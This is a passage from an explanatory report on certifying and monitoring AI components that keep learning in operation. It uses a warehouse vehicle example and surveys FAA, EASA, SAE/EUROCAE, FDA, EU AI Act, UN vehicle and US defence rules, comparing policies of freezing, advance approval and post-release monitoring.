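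Interventions can distort the training data too. If the backup brakes just in time, the log records a fast approach and a successful stop. A program that learns only from the outcome will count the fast approach as a success, so the log must also record which controller was in charge. Bansal and colleagues go further and send the violated limit back to the planner, which can then propose another route. In a separate simulation, this let the car finish 29 of 39 runs in which the older design would have stopped.

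### Harms that are hard to forbid

A shield can block only the states that someone has specified as forbidden. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) introduced faults into a simulated car's high-level commands that made it skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up its fuel budget. A Simplex safeguard against collisions detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44 per cent of its missions, the same as with no safeguard.

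Tsai and Hariri then added the checkpoints, restricted areas and budget to the monitor's conditions, and the success rate rose to 73 per cent. In a smaller test with a learned driving policy, the success rate rose from 28 to 75 per cent. On fault-free runs, the monitor rejected between 1 and 11 per cent of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it checked. In all 30 missions that still failed, the backup had taken over but could not prevent the failure.

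Their conditions were easy to write because a map shows where the checkpoints are. Other harms build up from actions that are each acceptable. Suppose the warehouse's route planner learns that staff at one loading bay rarely complain, and gradually sends that bay's pallets last. No trip breaks a rule or puts a vehicle in a forbidden position. The engineers could add a running count of late pallets for each bay and require the planner to keep it below a maximum, but only after somebody had noticed the pattern.

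## What do certifiers and regulators accept?

Among regulators, aviation authorities distinguish most clearly between frozen components and components that learn in operation. So far, they are preparing to approve only frozen ones.

### Learned AI and learning AI

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft and their equipment. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, dated July 2024, distinguishes "learned AI", which stays the same in the operating environment, from "learning AI", which keeps changing there. The distinction depends on whether the designer keeps direct control of the algorithm. The warehouse vehicle's frozen obstacle detector would count as learned AI, and its stopping-distance predictor as learning AI.

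For learned AI, the designer establishes safety before release, for all the conditions the product will meet during its life. Monitoring in service then becomes part of the aircraft's continued operational safety programme, the usual system for finding and correcting problems. The designer may train a better version on data from service, but must assure each new version before installing it, as in the outer loop of retraining. The FAA notes that this limits how often a designer can update a product, and wants methods that keep the work on each revision proportionate.

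The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI. Those regulations require equipment to perform its intended function and designers to reduce the effects of any failure to an acceptable level. The industry has no agreed way to show that a neural network complies, because engineers can't trace thousands of weights back to requirements. Standard software tests don't solve this problem. Testers normally check that their tests have exercised all the code, but Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

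Learning AI is harder to assure because nobody can qualify every version of it, so the FAA says assurance has to address the learning itself. A system might also get worse as it adapts, by learning something inaccurate, anomalous or true only where it was learned. The vehicle's ten clean stops are an example of the last problem. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning says that for systems which keep improving in service, assurance "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

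The FAA mentions active monitoring and recurrent certification as possible answers, and says that learning systems may need new regulations. Wilkinson and colleagues had seen no need for major regulatory change, but they were considering adaptive controllers with stability proofs. The FAA has to allow for learning systems of every kind. Recurrent certification would also need a limit on how much a system can change between examinations, since the warehouse vehicle can become unsafe in the painted aisle within three stops.

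The FAA thought that regulators and industry might agree on methods for highly critical learned AI within three to five years. It gave learning AI a lower priority and expected it to remain at the earliest stage of research for more than three years. None of the roadmap's milestones is specifically about assuring learning AI. The FAA planned periodic updates but does not appear to have published a later version.

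One item on the research list concerns the safeguards around a learned component. The FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safe behaviour isn't the primary system. The warehouse vehicle's backup can't be the primary system because it can only brake, and the vehicle has to deliver pallets. A manufacturer whose backup could do the whole job safely would find it harder to justify the learned component.

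### A neural network that recommends altitudes

The FAA wants to gain experience from applications where a failure would do little harm. Aviation engineers assign each function a design assurance level based on the worst effect its failure could have: A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) or E (no effect on safety). Higher levels require more rigorous evidence.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case at level D. Collins Aerospace, which employs Cofer, built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data, training procedure and test results to the FAA. The two then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the regulations and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, a document the FAA uses to settle new certification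 questions for a particular project.

This case was favourable because the pilot makes the decision, a poor recommendation does little harm, and engineers can presumably compare the network's answers with those of the older algorithm. An obstacle detector has no such algorithm to check against. The agreement is useful evidence that a frozen network can fit the existing rules, but it doesn't show how a network that keeps learning during operation could.

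### What Europe allows

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance rather than individual projects. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA defines "learning assurance" as the planned work that shows, with enough confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements and perform well enough on new data. EASA also extends the V-model into a W by adding a second V for collecting data, training the model and verifying the result.

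Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only components trained offline (separately from use) by supervised learning, meaning on examples labelled with the right answers. The model that flies is static and under configuration control. Even changing the computer that runs it requires engineers to analyse which evidence they must renew.

EASA also limits how critical the component may be. It initially excludes assurance levels A and B for supervised learning, and accepts only level D for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data. It does not let developers reduce the assurance level of parts within a machine-learning constituent, its term for a trained model and the hardware and software grouped with it. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean a learned component gets no credit merely for being part of a larger system. On that reading, engineers who put a verified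 speed limiter around a learned predictor couldn't assume that EASA would ask for less evidence about the predictor.

In June 2026, EASA released a draft of the next issue of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Including reinforcement learning doesn't mean the draft permits learning in operation, because a developer can train an agent in a simulator and freeze it before the first flight.

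Detailed European rules are also still at the proposal stage. In an account for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists a notice of proposed amendment from November 2025 with specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect worsening performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment, but these questions apply to frozen components as well as to those that keep learning.

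### The joint industry standard

Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing ARP6983, also numbered ED-324, to give engineers the detail they need beyond a regulator's principles. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA on the seventh draft, the first issue covers only non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning. The committee lists the exclusion of online learning among the draft's safety measures.

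The draft standard covers aircraft only up to level C, the same limit EASA sets. For air traffic software, it goes up to the second most critical level, one level further than EASA's 2024 paper. If the hazard assessment gives a level above these limits, developers are not allowed to use the standard at all.

The committee's reasoning assumes that the model stays fixed. SAE International and EUROCAE say that a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. This works for the frozen obstacle detector, whose status changes only if someone finds a problem or its operating conditions change. The predictor keeps learning, so a single verdict on it could be out of date a few stops later.

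Publication has taken longer than the committee planned. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still lists the standard as under development, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026. A second issue of the standard is to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning. As the end of 2026 approaches, aviation therefore has a nearly finished standard for frozen components but no comparable document for components that learn in flight.

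### Approving changes in advance

American medical regulation offers an intermediate policy. A 2022 change to US law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again each time. In its December 2024 guidance for software that uses AI, the FDA asks for three parts:

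- A description of the modifications, including whether people or software will put them into effect, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way.
- A modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and install the update.
- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

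Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining for a new make of scanner if the new version misses no more strokes than the old one on scans from both the new and the existing machines. The company couldn't use the plan to start detecting tumours, because that would change the device's purpose. It also shouldn't test every version on the same reserved scans, because a long series of updates could overfit to them.

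A plan can specify either the permitted results of learning or the procedure that produces them. For the warehouse vehicle, specifying the results is enough if painted concrete is the worst floor and the vehicle never has more than 2.0 metres of clear floor ahead. The maker could ask for approval of every deceleration estimate up to 2.1 metres per second squared. A lower estimate always means a lower speed, so evidence that the vehicle stops in time with an estimate of 2.1 covers the whole range. The predictor could then update after every stop and stay within the range the authority had approved.

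The obstacle detector's parameters have no such order, so engineers can't test one extreme version and draw conclusions about the rest. The authority would have to approve a procedure for data collection, retraining and testing, and rely on the tests to catch a harmful version. The statistical gates that limit the total error over many updates could be part of that procedure, though they would make each successive update slower to approve.

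### Continued learning in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which covers many industries, directly addresses systems that continue to learn after sale. Under Article 43, a provider of a high-risk system must normally repeat the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows the system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Changes to a learning system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

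The exemption resembles the FDA's plan and also depends on how precisely the provider can describe the changes. An assessor can check whether an estimate stays at or below 2.1, but would learn almost nothing about what the system might do next year from a statement that it "will improve with experience."

Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the inputs to later operations, and to address any remaining feedback loops with suitable measures. The predictor with separate estimates for high and low speeds had such a loop, and the weekly fast stop in an empty bay would be a suitable measure. Article 15 doesn't specify how to find these loops, so the engineers would still have to analyse the vehicle and its route planner together.

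The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. As originally adopted, it would apply to most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already subject to EU safety law from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

Aircraft are regulated differently. Article 108 of the Act amends EU aviation law so that future aviation rules take account of the technical requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, and EASA drafted its 2025 proposal in response to that section. Aviation rule-makers therefore have to consider feedback loops, which Article 15 covers, but the exemption for predetermined changes doesn't carry over to aircraft automatically because it is in Article 43, outside that section.

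### Vehicles and weapons

United Nations Regulation No. 156 governs software updates for cars in the countries that apply it. A manufacturer must run an approved system for managing updates, track which software each vehicle type has, and assess whether an update affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority before releasing the update.

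The regulation treats an update as a package that upgrades the software to a new version, including any change to its configuration parameters. This fits a quarterly release of a retrained predictor. A car that adjusted its own braking estimate after every stop would receive no package, so there would be nothing to examine under the procedure when the estimate changed. The manufacturer could submit the update rule itself for approval, but then the assessment would have to cover every estimate the rule could produce.

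The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, also requires new evidence when a system changes. Under the January 2023 version, a weapon changed after initial operational testing must undergo further verification and testing to confirm that it has kept its safety features. This is workable for occasional releases, but a weapon that learned during each mission would need testing after each one. In practice, that would push its developers towards freezing it and retraining it between releases.

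### Three policies compared

These rules amount to three policies, which an authority can combine.

| Policy | What the authority approves | What may then change without a new approval | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze and re-release | One version | Nothing the component has learned | The version no longer suits its surroundings |
| Approve changes in advance | A version, and a range or procedure for changing it | Anything the plan covers | The plan permits a harmful change |
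| Monitor after release | A starting version and a way of watching it | Anything the monitor tolerates | Harm occurs before the monitor reacts |

The other two policies also include monitoring, because even a frozen component can meet unfamiliar conditions. As the only control on learning, monitoring works poorly where a single failure is serious. Suppose an update raises the rate of failed stops to 1 in 1,000 and reaches all 50 vehicles at once. The fleet makes 10,000 stops a day, so there would be about ten collisions on the first day. The monitor would detect the problem quickly, but only by counting those collisions. The same policy would be reasonable for late deliveries, where ten failures are an inconvenience.

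Advance approval is the most promising policy for learning in operation if engineers can describe the permitted changes and show that all of them are acceptable. The vehicle's single estimate meets this condition under the stated assumptions about floors and clearances. For a large network, advance approval is closer to permission for the manufacturer to re-release it faster by running tests the authority has already agreed to.

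### The case for freezing

The best argument for freezing a predictor is that evidence about it accumulates. In 90 days, 50 vehicles with the same frozen predictor make 900,000 stops. If none fails, and the stops are independent and representative of future use, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 300,000 stops. If every vehicle learns after every stop, the same record may cover 900,000 different versions. It then provides some evidence about how the learning procedure performs in the floor conditions of those 90 days, but little about the version a particular vehicle is running today.

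Freezing also makes accidents easier to investigate. Investigators can load the version that was running and repeat the situation, and once they find a fault, the manufacturer knows that every copy has it. With a system that learns during operation, they need its exact state at the moment of the accident. EASA asks for data recording partly to support such investigations. Recording would be easy for the vehicle, whose learned state is one number, but a large network that changed continuously would need far more storage.

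Responsibility is also clearer when the designer chose and tested the version in use. The FAA insists that an AI system is a tool and can't be accountable, so responsibility for its performance rests with the designer and developer, and a designer who tested that version can reasonably accept this. But if the vehicle learned an unsafe estimate because the warehouse's route planner kept sending it down clean aisles, the designer, the planner's supplier and the warehouse owner could each blame the others.

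Freezing a predictor becomes a disadvantage when conditions change faster than new versions can be released. Suppose dust halves a vehicle's deceleration from 2.0 to 1.0 metres per second squared throughout a crowded warehouse, where there is never more than 2.0 metres of clear floor. A learning predictor that starts at 2.0 lowers its estimate to 1.35 after ten stops, or a twentieth of a working day, and from then on the vehicle stops in time. If retraining, testing and approving a new version takes 30 days, each vehicle with a frozen predictor makes 6,000 stops with the wrong estimate.

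An operator can avoid most of this danger without the vehicles learning, if the maker has provided an approved emergency setting. Someone would still have to notice the dust, but the warehouse could then tell every vehicle to assume a deceleration of 1.0 metre per second squared until the new version arrives. Where a vehicle has 2.0 metres of clear floor, its permitted speed would fall from 2.0 to about 1.5 metres per second, and it would stop safely.

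The obstacle detector has no equivalent setting. If the warehouse starts hanging clear plastic sheets that the frozen detector misses, the operator has to take them down or keep the vehicles out of the aisles where they hang until the manufacturer releases a version that detects them.
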